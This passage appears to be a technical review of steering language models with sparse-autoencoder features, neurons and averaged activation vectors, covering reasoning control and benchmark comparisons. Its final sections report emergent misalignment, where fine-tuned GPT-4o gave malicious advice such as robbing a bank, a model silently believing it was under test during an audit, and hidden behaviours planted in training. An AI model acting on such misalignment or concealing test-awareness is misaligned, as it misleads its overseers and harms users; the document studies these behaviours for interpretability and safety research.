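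Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) ran a related experiment in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, where longer traces brought no clear benefit. They trained a crosscoder, which is like an SAE but reads two models at once, on layer 15 of R1-Llama-8B and its base model. They used gradients to select the 50 features that most raised the probability of "wait" as the next word and the 50 that most lowered it. They then steered each feature on one prompt, at ten strengths between −1.5 and 1.5 times the length of the activation.

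When Troitskii and colleagues added features that promote "wait", the next "wait" came slightly later on average, although it should have come sooner. They attribute this to oversteering, and many of these features produced strings like "WaitWait". Even their smallest change, half the activation's length, was about as large as the one at which Louapre's Llama answers broke down, so their ten settings provide little evidence about small changes.

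They also steered four features at a strength of 1.5 on 100 mathematics problems, but only for the first 100 tokens, because steering the whole trace degraded it. Traces became 21 to 45% longer. Accuracy was 81% without steering and 79 to 84% with three of the features. The fourth feature, the only one that promotes "wait", lengthened the traces most and lowered accuracy to 61%.

### Choosing features by the strategy they produce

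A model can also reason for the same length of time in a different way. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, tried to control which of five strategies a model uses. Their method, SAE-Steering, selects features by what they do to the output:

1. Collect 50 passages from a model's traces for each strategy, and pick out typical words. For backtracking these are "earlier", "previous", "initial" and "back".
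2. Use the logit lens to estimate which tokens each feature promotes. Keep a feature if at least two of its top ten tokens are typical of the strategy and it promotes them strongly enough. This removes over 99% of the features.
3. Steer each remaining feature at a strength of 15, and lower the strength by 1 at a time until the text stops repeating itself. Average the resulting strengths over the validation examples.
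4. Continue 50 partly written traces for 512 tokens, with and without steering, and ask GPT-4o whether the steered version shows more of the strategy. Keep the feature that succeeds most often.

The selected features were tested on 200 traces for AIME problems and 200 for GPQA questions, with three judge models voting. The table gives the share of AIME traces in which steering increased the strategy. The comparison vectors come from the average difference between passages with and without the strategy.

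| Strategy | R1-Llama-8B, vector | R1-Llama-8B, SAE feature | Qwen3-8B, vector | Qwen3-8B, SAE feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restating the problem | 69% | 88% | 74% | 92% |
| Planning the next steps | 82% | 86% | 85% | 92% |
| Backtracking | 67% | 69% | 55% | 78% |
| Checking by another method | 48% | 76% | 51% | 70% |
| Testing an assumption | 34% | 41% | 52% | 65% |

The SAE features had an average success rate of 76% on AIME and 87% on GPQA, about 15 points higher than the vectors. The advantage varied widely, and for backtracking in R1-Llama-8B it was only 2 points, well within the margin of error. A success means that the strategy appeared more often than without steering, by any amount, so the rates measure how often the effect had the intended sign but not how large it was. Step 3 also puts every feature near the upper edge of its useful range, so the results don't cover weaker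 pushes.

Fang and colleagues argue that the features encode more than keywords, because directly raising the logits of the same keywords succeeded only 41% of the time on AIME. For example, after the logit of "another" was raised, the model wrote the word but kept testing values the same way. Steering with a feature for checking by another method made it change its approach.

This comparison is less informative than it seems, because the main experiments steer the model's last layer. If the SAE is applied to that layer's output, as is usual, only the final normalisation and the unembedding come afterwards, and attention can't carry the change to later tokens. Steering can then affect the trace only by changing which words the model writes. The comparison shows that shifting the whole vocabulary in a learned pattern works better than promoting four or five words. Steering features in earlier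 layers of Qwen3-8B, from about layer 20 of 36 onwards, controlled strategies about as well, and in those layers it could do more than change which words the model writes.

To test whether steering could correct mistakes, Fang and colleagues collected wrong answers, inserted "wait" at the end of the reasoning, and steered the continuation. A small trained network, the router, chose one of 15 features for each case. The table shows the share of wrong answers that the model corrected.

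| Model and test | "Wait" only | "Wait" and steering |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B, MATH-500 | 21% | 33% |
| R1-Llama-8B, AIME 2025 | 1% | 6% |
| R1-Llama-8B, GPQA | 6% | 12% |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 18% | 24% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 7% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B, GPQA | 5% | 12% |

The average gain of 7 points, which Fang and colleagues call an improvement in absolute accuracy, was measured among answers already known to be wrong. R1-Llama-8B gave 495 wrong answers in 4,000 attempts at MATH-500, so correcting another 12% of them would raise its overall accuracy by about 1.5 points. The overall gain could be smaller or negative if the same treatment also made correct answers wrong. Some of the benefit may also come from the router, which used thousands of other problems to learn which feature tends to help.

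Subtracting a feature also worked in the expected direction. Subtracting the feature for checking by another method reduced R1-Llama-8B's use of that strategy from 13 times per AIME trace to 9, and shortened the traces from about 14,000 tokens to 12,000. Accuracy fell from 46.7% to 43.3%, a difference of one problem out of 30.

### One push at the first token

All these experiments changed reasoning that was already under way, but in January 2026, He and colleagues showed that steering only the first generated token can start reasoning. They told six models to answer school mathematics problems without explanation, and compared the results with those from a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning. The average number of tokens is in brackets.

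| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer, steered | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5% (17) | 73.3% (83) | 79.3% (234) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.7% (12) | 88.8% (53) | 96.1% (268) |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.9% (14) | 60.6% (357) | 59.7% (400) |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5% (32) | 60.0% (141) | 61.1% (421) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.4% (6) | 74.0% (243) | 78.1% (193) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.2% (5) | 70.9% (101) | 92.7% (181) |

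These are the largest gains in correctness from steering in any of the studies. They don't come from disturbing the model in general, since steering random features from the same layer of Llama 3.1 8B gave an average accuracy of 26.1%. In five of the six models, steered answers came within 8 points of the step-by-step prompt's accuracy or slightly exceeded it, usually with much less text. Gemma 3 12B stayed 22 points behind.

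On GPQA, steering and the step-by-step prompt brought little or no benefit, possibly because of a limit on answer length. He and colleagues instead conclude that these questions depend less on reasoning in steps. But the two Qwen models' step-by-step answers averaged 508 and 510 tokens with little variation, which suggests that a limit of about 512 cut most of them off, and their accuracy was below the 25% expected from guessing. When R1-Llama-8B had room to write over 3,500 tokens, steering raised its GPQA score from 34.3% to 41.4%. The same limit may have lowered the Qwen models' step-by-step scores in the table, making steering look better by comparison.

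He and colleagues interpret the feature in Llama 3.1 8B as a signal for entering a reasoning mode, because its activation was higher under the step-by-step prompt but unrelated to whether the answer was correct. Adding the feature when the prompt already asked for reasoning raised accuracy only from 79.3% to 84.1%. If the feature works like a switch, accuracy on each problem should jump at some strength and then stay level. They report only one strength per model, so we can't tell from their data whether this happens.

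Also, step-by-step prompts probably do not work through this feature. Under such a prompt, its peak activation in the first 20 tokens averaged only 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.41, which suggests it was close to zero in most answers. Steering the feature is enough to start the reasoning, but the model seems able to reason without the feature.

### What suppression removes

Suppressing a feature tests whether reasoning depends on it. He et al. subtracted the contributions of 25 features in Qwen3-4B while prompting it to reason step by step. Accuracy on school mathematics fell from 61.1% to 12.1%, although the answers grew from 421 to 479 tokens. On logic puzzles, accuracy fell from 98.8% to 62.8%. Suppressing 25 equally active features unrelated to reasoning would show how much of the drop in accuracy comes from general damage to the model.

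*Thinking vs. NoThinking* (Cheng, Lu et al., August 2026) compared two modes of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's outputs. In thinking mode, the model writes a reasoning trace before answering, and in non-thinking mode the trace is empty. Cheng, Lu and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each mode. On easy problems, reasoning words such as "therefore" made up 6.1% of the tokens that activated the top features in thinking mode and 2.9% in non-thinking mode. On medium-difficulty problems, the shares were 5.5% and 5.3%.

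They then suppressed each of the three most active features in thinking mode, but only while the model was writing its trace. They reduced the feature's activation from $f_i(x)$ to $(1 - s)\, f_i(x)$, with the strength $s$ set to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 or 1, to find the thresholds at which behaviour changes. However, the paper gives only one result per feature, without the strength used, and gives no thresholds.

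| Measure | Feature 28634 | Feature 4416 | Feature 8893 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in length | +454% | +410% | +107% |
| Change in words like "wait", per 1,000 tokens | +34.2 | −19.4 | −4.3 |
| Change in formulas, per 1,000 tokens | −40.3 | −35.2 | −29.5 |
| Final answers in the required box | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Change in word variety | −63% | −37% | −42% |

Suppressing any of the three features made the output longer and almost eliminated properly formatted answers. Words of doubt became more common with one feature and rarer with the other two, so style didn't change consistently with length either.

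Cheng and colleagues interpret the extra length as the model compensating for a missing core part of its reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the model got stuck in loops and never reached an end. The loss of word variety fits this explanation, though variety also falls in any text that becomes several times longer. The researchers selected the features for their total activation, not for a link to reasoning, so removing them may damage any kind of text. Suppressing similarly active features from non-reasoning text would test this.

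### The case that these features track vocabulary

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, question whether such features are related to reasoning. (They are a different team from Ma, Mei and Sala, who tested combinations of features.) Researchers often find reasoning features by comparing activations on reasoning traces with activations on other text. But words like "wait" and "let" also appear much more often in reasoning traces, so this method would also select a feature that only detects those words.

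They also argue that SAEs favour such features because of the sparsity penalty. In their simplified model, the activation on a reasoning trace is

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a recurring verbal cue. The vector $g$ stands for everything that varies between traces, such as the phrasing and the choice of steps, and is spread randomly over $m$ other directions, all perpendicular to each other and to $v_1$. Suppose an SAE already has exactly these directions in its dictionary. To minimise its loss, it reduces the size of every coefficient by $\lambda/2$ and sets any coefficient smaller than that to zero.

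With $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the cue's coefficient falls from 1 to 0.75. The rest of the activation has the same total length as the cue, but each of its coefficients is typically $1/\sqrt{m}$. The SAE keeps about 42% of the squared length of this part when $m$ is 4 (a typical coefficient of 0.5), but about 0.2% when $m$ is 100 (a typical coefficient of 0.1). Ma and colleagues prove that this share falls exponentially as $m$ grows, and that a similar limit holds for SAEs that keep a fixed number of features.

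The result assumes that the cue is the only thing reasoning traces have in common. If models also had a stable direction for being in a reasoning mode, the SAE would keep it as easily as the cue. The theorem therefore shows how an SAE could miss reasoning, but not that it does. Ma and colleagues treat it as motivation for their experiments.

They ran those experiments in 22 configurations, combining six models with different layers and two collections of reasoning text. In each, they took the 100 features whose activations differed most between reasoning and web text. For each feature, they found the words and short phrases that activated it most strongly and inserted a few of them into web text. They measured the effect as the rise in average activation divided by the standard deviation.

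Inserting a handful of tokens strongly activated a large share of the supposed reasoning features. In the 14 configurations of the main results, 23 to 66% of features rose by at least 0.8 standard deviations, with an average of 44%. If rises as small as 0.2 standard deviations are included, 45 to 90% of features responded, depending on the configuration. Ma and colleagues tried several ways of inserting the tokens and counted the strongest effect, which also raises these numbers.

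For features that didn't respond, another model, Gemini 3 Pro, guessed what each one detects and wrote counterexamples. Some were texts without reasoning that had to raise the feature above half its highest activation on the reasoning examples. Others were paraphrases of reasoning traces that had to keep the meaning but bring the feature below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds and rejected all 248 features it examined, often because they responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

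A score of 248 out of 248 could mean that all the features are superficial or that almost no feature could pass. Running the same search on a feature with an accepted meaning, such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, would help to tell which is true. The experiments also measured how a model responds when it reads another model's reasoning. A feature that matters when the model works on a problem itself might behave differently.

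Finally, Ma and colleagues steered three features in Gemma 3 12B at twice their maximum activation:

| Feature | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

The abstract describes these as "minimal changes", but adjusting two of the features lowered the GPQA score by 18 and 24 points, to below chance. The adjustment may have been too strong for this model. Three features are also too few to contradict the results of Galichin and colleagues, who used the same formula at the same strength. Only 9 of their 46 features clearly raised accuracy on MATH-500, so three chosen at random from the 46 would include none of those nine about half the time.

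### Whether a verbal cue can change the reasoning

Steering a feature that represents only a word like "wait" could still change a model's reasoning, because the model continues from what it has already written. Inserting "wait" after a wrong answer led R1-Llama-8B to correct 21% of its errors on MATH-500, compared with 14% when it was prompted to reflect and answer again.

In models trained on a mixture of straightforward solutions and traces with backtracking, *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) found that changing the first words of a trace, for instance to "Let" or "To", could switch a model between the two. This could greatly change the length of the trace and the model's accuracy on the same question. The first-token steering by He and colleagues may work this way, since it made "Let" the most probable first word in Llama 3.1 8B. Starting the response with "Let", without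 steering, would show how much of the gain comes from the word alone.

However, a stronger cue does not always help. The feature from Troitskii and colleagues that promotes "wait" made traces longer and answers worse. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* reports that backtracking helped with arithmetic under altered rules but hurt on factual questions. So even if checking increased in proportion to the coefficient, accuracy could rise on one task and fall on another.

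Another reply to Ma and colleagues is that their tests concern what activates a feature, whereas steering depends on how the feature affects the output, and a feature that does well on one measure can do poorly on the other. Fang and colleagues compared selecting features by their effect on logits with selecting them by ReasonScore, which uses activations. Of the features selected by their effect on logits, 61% in R1-Llama-8B and 52% in Qwen3-8B could control a strategy, compared with 33% and 27% of an equal number selected by ReasonScore. This supports selecting features by their effect on the output, but it doesn't show that the selected features represent reasoning, since Fang and colleagues looked for features that promote particular words. Ma and colleagues accept that such features can be useful for control, but object to calling them reasoning features without further tests.

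Some features seem to respond to more than vocabulary. He and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to restate problems using "First", "Next" and "Therefore" without working anything out. The reasoning feature they studied was even less active than when the model answered directly. This test is easier to pass than Ma and colleagues' test, because those three words may not be the ones that activate the feature most.

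Galichin and colleagues checked whether their 46 features also appear in an SAE for the base model, which DeepSeek later trained to reason. When the base model processed R1's traces, only 4% of the features appeared, compared with 51 to 60% when the reasoning model processed them. If the features only detected words, they should have appeared in both cases, because the text was the same. However, a feature counted as present only if the SAE contained a nearly parallel direction, and fine-tuning may have rotated the directions without changing what they detect.

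A more direct test would be to steer a feature while preventing the model from writing the words that feature promotes. If the model still backtracked or checked its work more often, the feature's effect on reasoning would not depend only on those words. Repeating the test at several strengths would show how strategy changes with steering strength, separately from style.

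## Feature steering compared with prompting, training and other directions

A developer who wants a model to talk about the Golden Gate Bridge can also prompt it to, or train it on examples. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) compared these methods with feature steering on Google's Gemma 2 models and found that feature steering performed far worse than both.

### How AxBench scores an answer

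The benchmark covers layers 10 and 20 of the 2B model and layers 20 and 31 of the 9B model. For each layer, the researchers drew 500 concepts from the automatic labels of SAE features. They generated 144 training examples per concept, half of them answers that contain the concept, for less than one cent in total. SAE steering uses only the label, while the trained methods learn from the examples.

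Each model then answered ten general instructions per concept. A judge model gave every answer 0, 1 or 2 points for expressing the concept ($c$), following the instruction ($i$) and fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$H = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 have a harmonic mean $H$ of $3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5$. If the last score, $f$, could be 0.1, $H$ would be $3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 10) = 0.27$. As $f$ approaches zero, $1/f$ grows without limit and $H$ falls to zero, however good the other two scores are.

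This matters most for methods with a narrow useful range, as three invented answers show:

| Push | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Ordinary mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too weak | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| In the useful range | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.2 |
| Too strong | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The useful range of coefficients also differs between prompts. If the chosen coefficient suits four prompts in ten, and those answers score 1.2 while the rest score 0, the average is only 0.48. Steering with an instruction in the prompt doesn't require choosing a coefficient.

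For the steering methods, Wu and colleagues tried 14 factors per concept, measured in multiples of the highest recorded activation. They used five of the ten instructions to choose the best factor and the other five to score it. The table shows averages over the four layers. The last column is derived from these averages. An answer without a zero scores between 1 and 2, so the average limits how many such answers there can be.

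| Method | Score | Wins against SAE features | Answers without a zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 94.5% | 45–89% |
| LoReFT (trained edit to the activations) | 0.741 | 89.0% | 37–74% |
| LoRA (small trained addition to the weights) | 0.615 | 82.5% | 31–62% |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained direction) | 0.543 | 81.8% | 27–54% |
| Averaged-activation vector | 0.239 | 58.7% | 12–24% |
| SAE feature | 0.165 | | 8–17% |

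At least five in six SAE-steered answers therefore failed completely on one of the three criteria, even at the chosen factor.

ReFT-r1 is the most informative comparison, because it also steers by adding a multiple of a single direction. It trains that direction to detect the concept and to make the example answers more probable. Its score is more than three times that of the SAE features, so most of the features' shortfall can't come from the limits of adding one vector. But training doesn't guarantee a good direction, since a simpler trained vector had the lowest score, 0.026.

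Wu and colleagues also found that a larger steering factor lowered the instruction score for every method. As the factor increased, the concept score rose and then fell in the earlier layers, but rose fairly steadily in the later layers. An experimenter can turn a coefficient up or down, which is an advantage over a prompt, but AxBench's ranking doesn't measure this because it uses only the best factor for each concept.

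### The dispute over labels and coefficients

SAEs did poorly on AxBench, and in 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team also published negative results for them on practical tasks and made SAE research a lower priority. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites the team's post.

AxBench may have underrated SAE steering by choosing poor steering factors. If 12% of a concept's answers score above zero at the best factor, the five answers used to judge that factor would all score zero about half the time ($0.88^5 = 53\%$), and the benchmark could easily pick a worse factor.

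Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic labels also partly explain the low scores, because they tend to describe single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. When they instead chose the feature that best detected each concept in the training examples, the detection score (AUROC) rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, to 0.157. Arad and colleagues raised the average steering score by using output scores to filter out features that steer badly.

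In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, went further and relabelled the features of Gemma 2 9B with human data:

1. Run posts from a Stack Exchange forum through the model and record the share of tokens on which each feature is active.
2. Measure how well that share predicts the tags that users gave the posts, such as "baseball".
3. Discard tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001.
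4. Keep the 50 best pairs of feature and tag.

The researchers clamped each feature to 20 different values, generated 20 answers at each value, and used cross-validation to choose the best one. With tags from several of the eleven forums, the features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but prompting still scored higher.

Wu and colleagues state that they chose a steering factor for every concept in AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen write instead that AxBench used one coefficient for all features, and they present their individual coefficients as a correction. Their finer search for coefficients also seems to explain little of their improvement over AxBench. When they steered 100 random features under the original labels, the scores were about as low as in AxBench. The better results therefore come mainly from which features they chose and how they labeled them.

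Their paper's full title claims that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines", but the comparison with LoRA uses different concepts. The forum topics were probably easier, since prompting also scored higher on them than on AxBench's concepts. A developer may also need a concept that none of the 50 best-matched features represents.

The features came close to prompting on the concept score, so most of the remaining gap must come from instruction following and fluency. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and doubt its use in products. They also found answers that were clearly on topic but received a concept score of 0. Because the overall score is a harmonic mean, one such mistake by the judge reduces the answer's overall score to 0.

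The LoRA score also varies between studies. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a LoRA score of 0.914 on AxBench's concepts with Gemma 2 2B, compared with about 0.64 in the original benchmark. Matching the original score is therefore a modest achievement. The paper also reports 0.867 for a "shift adapter", which appears to train only vectors that it adds to the activations. If so, adding well-trained vectors can score within about 5% of LoRA, which changes the model's weights.

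### Averaged-activation vectors

Averaged vectors and SAE features both scored poorly in AxBench, and averaged vectors beat SAE features by a much smaller margin than prompting did. Xie's October 2025 comparison shows how strongly the result depends on the task. Xie removed a formatting instruction from prompts for Gemma 2 9B and tried to restore its effect by steering. The averaged vector was the mean difference between activations with and without the instruction. For the SAE, Xie chose features that were among the most active at the last prompt token only when the instruction was present.

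| Method | JSON format | All lowercase |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged vector | 97.6% | 95.6% |
| Best SAE feature | 43.9% | 92.2% |
| Adding the word "JSON" to the prompt | 67.1% | |
| Giving the full instruction | | 80.0% |

The percentages are consistent with test sets of 82 and 90 prompts, so the lowercase results differ by only three answers and the JSON results by 44.

An averaged vector includes everything the instruction changes, while an SAE feature is at most one part of that change. With the averaged JSON vector, every answer began with "fastjson". Adding that word to the prompt worked less well than the vector, so the vector did more than suggest a first word.

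Labels helped little in choosing a feature. The three JSON candidates all had JSON-related labels but achieved 44%, 26% and 0%. The two lowercase features worked well even though their labels had no obvious connection to lowercase text.

Other comparisons favour SAE features. Xie reports that a single feature with a decaying coefficient beat averaged vectors on school mathematics, and Fang and colleagues found an advantage of about 15 points for controlling reasoning strategies. They had first tested their candidate features by steering with them. An SAE offers thousands of directions to try, but this is an advantage only if someone has the resources to run the trials.

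### Neurons as ready-made directions

The neurons in a language model's MLP layers already provide steering directions, so researchers don't have to train an SAE or collect contrasting examples to compute an averaged vector. Each neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed output vector and adds the result to the residual stream, just as an SAE's decoder does with a feature. Steering along a neuron's output vector is therefore the same operation as steering along a decoder direction.

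*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that such vectors steer open models about as well as trained methods do. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons without labelled examples, using the passages that activate them most, automatic descriptions of them, and the J-lens, a tool that shows what a neuron's output contributes. Trained methods in AxBench scored from 0.026 to 0.741, so the strength of this result depends on which methods were in the comparison.

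The usual reason for training SAEs is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, argues that researchers concluded this by looking at what activates neurons rather than at what the neurons promote. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for a question about a password cracker and for one about the author of a Gospel, but it promotes "John" in both cases (John the Ripper and the apostle John). In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

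Steering with neurons also risks getting the sign wrong, as the "John" neuron shows. Unlike an SAE feature, a neuron can have a negative activation, and this neuron promotes "John" only when its activation is negative. Adding a positive multiple of its output vector should therefore make "John" less likely. An experimenter has to check the sign before testing whether the effect grows with the coefficient.

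Researchers at Goodfire make a broader case for neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread the early evidence for superposition and can study networks without untangling them first. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, which raised its loss by only 2.9%. Most of the model's neurons had a single function or a clearly dominant one.

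That figure comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on loss to 23 open models. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons on each token and the largest needed 21.5%. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many, so a smaller share doesn't mean there is less to interpret.

If neurons steer as well as trained directions, steering alone isn't enough reason to use an SAE. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* supports this, concluding that many transcoder features are essentially neurons. An SAE on the residual stream can still combine the outputs of many neurons and attention heads into one feature. This could be useful for steering facts, because Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons. The choice between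 neurons and SAE features may matter less for the shape of the response curve, since a large push along a neuron's vector passes through the same normalisation steps as a push along any other.

### Persona features and emergent misalignment

Steering can also test a causal claim, and for that purpose it doesn't have to beat prompting. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used it in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (June 2025) to investigate emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrowly bad data, such as insecure code or wrong advice about car maintenance, can start to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. After training on wrong car advice, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money with suggestions such as robbing a bank.

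The OpenAI team looked for its cause as follows:

1. Train an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o.
2. Record each feature's average activation on 44 test prompts before and after the harmful fine-tuning, and select 1,000 features whose activation rose strongly.
3. Add each feature's decoder direction to the original GPT-4o, first at a fixed strength and then at a strength adjusted to keep incoherent answers at or below 10%.
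4. Keep the ten features that produce the most misalignment, and subtract them in the fine-tuned models.

The most effective feature is active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and the team named it "toxic persona". Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The subtraction result is the stronger evidence, because step 3 had selected features by the effect of adding them. It also tests the fine-tuned models directly, which matters because a feature could misalign the original model without being involved in how fine-tuning misaligned it.

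The team plotted the misalignment score against steering strength, measured in units of the typical activation length. Each curve ends at the strongest setting that meets the 10% limit on incoherence, so the plots would not show any peak or reversal at higher strengths.

The kind of misalignment varies among the ten features. The toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm and satire caused factual errors. No single feature reproduced the full pattern of any fine-tuned model.

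The toxic persona feature's natural activation also rose before the behaviour appeared. When 5% of the training data was bad, the feature was already substantially more active, but the misalignment score was still zero. Mild misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. A steady shift in log-odds could produce this pattern. For example, moving from −9 to −6 raises a probability from 0.01% to 0.25%, which a test with 44 prompts would probably miss.

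Further training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced misalignment to 0.1% in the model that had been trained on insecure code. This fix did not require steering, although steering had helped to explain the problem.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) applies the same design to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, using public SAEs. It adds features to aligned models and subtracts them from misaligned ones, again with a 10% limit on incoherence. The strengths differ between model families because their decoder vectors differ in length.

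### What random and unrelated features add

A change in behaviour after steering could come from the feature's meaning or simply from disturbing the model's activations. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested random directions of the same length, which helps separate the two. Random SAE features, which He and colleagues used, are a stricter control because later layers may respond more strongly to learned directions than to arbitrary ones.

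The control features also have to be selected in the same way as the features being tested. Suppose that steering any of 1,000 unrelated features changes a misalignment score only by chance, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The ten highest scores would still average about 5 points above the mean, so comparing those ten features with one random feature would suggest a real effect where there is none. A fair test would either compare the selected ten with the ten highest-scoring of 1,000 random features or measure the selected ten again on new prompts.

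Features with similar descriptions can also serve as controls. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes ten groups of three to five features that look alike, but only one feature in each group steers the answer to a given prompt. For "What is the color of a sapphire?", three features seemed related to blue, judging by the tokens they promote. However, one of them was not specific to blue, either in the text that activates it or in its effects on later features. Comparing against random features would not have revealed this, because that comparison can only rule out general damage as the cause of the effect.

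Even a well-controlled result shows only that a direction can cause a behaviour, not that the model normally uses that direction. Hewitt's trained vectors give reason for caution, and Hewitt advises researchers to rely on strong evaluations instead of assuming that directions correspond to concepts.

### Audits before release

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. This method does not need an SAE. Anthropic used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and the descriptions revealed cases where Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so.

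A description like this is evidence about what the model represents, but it doesn't show that the belief changed the model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with independent methods, including other interpretability techniques and changes to the prompt. Intervening on the activation would test the causal claim more directly. In principle, an auditor could edit the description, use their second model to reconstruct an activation from each version, and steer along the difference between the two activations.

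Neurons may also be useful in audits. Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the original versions, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours planted during training. This task is easier than auditing a new frontier model because the original version provides a baseline. The OpenAI team had the same advantage with GPT-4o, and it also knew in advance which behaviour it wanted to explain.
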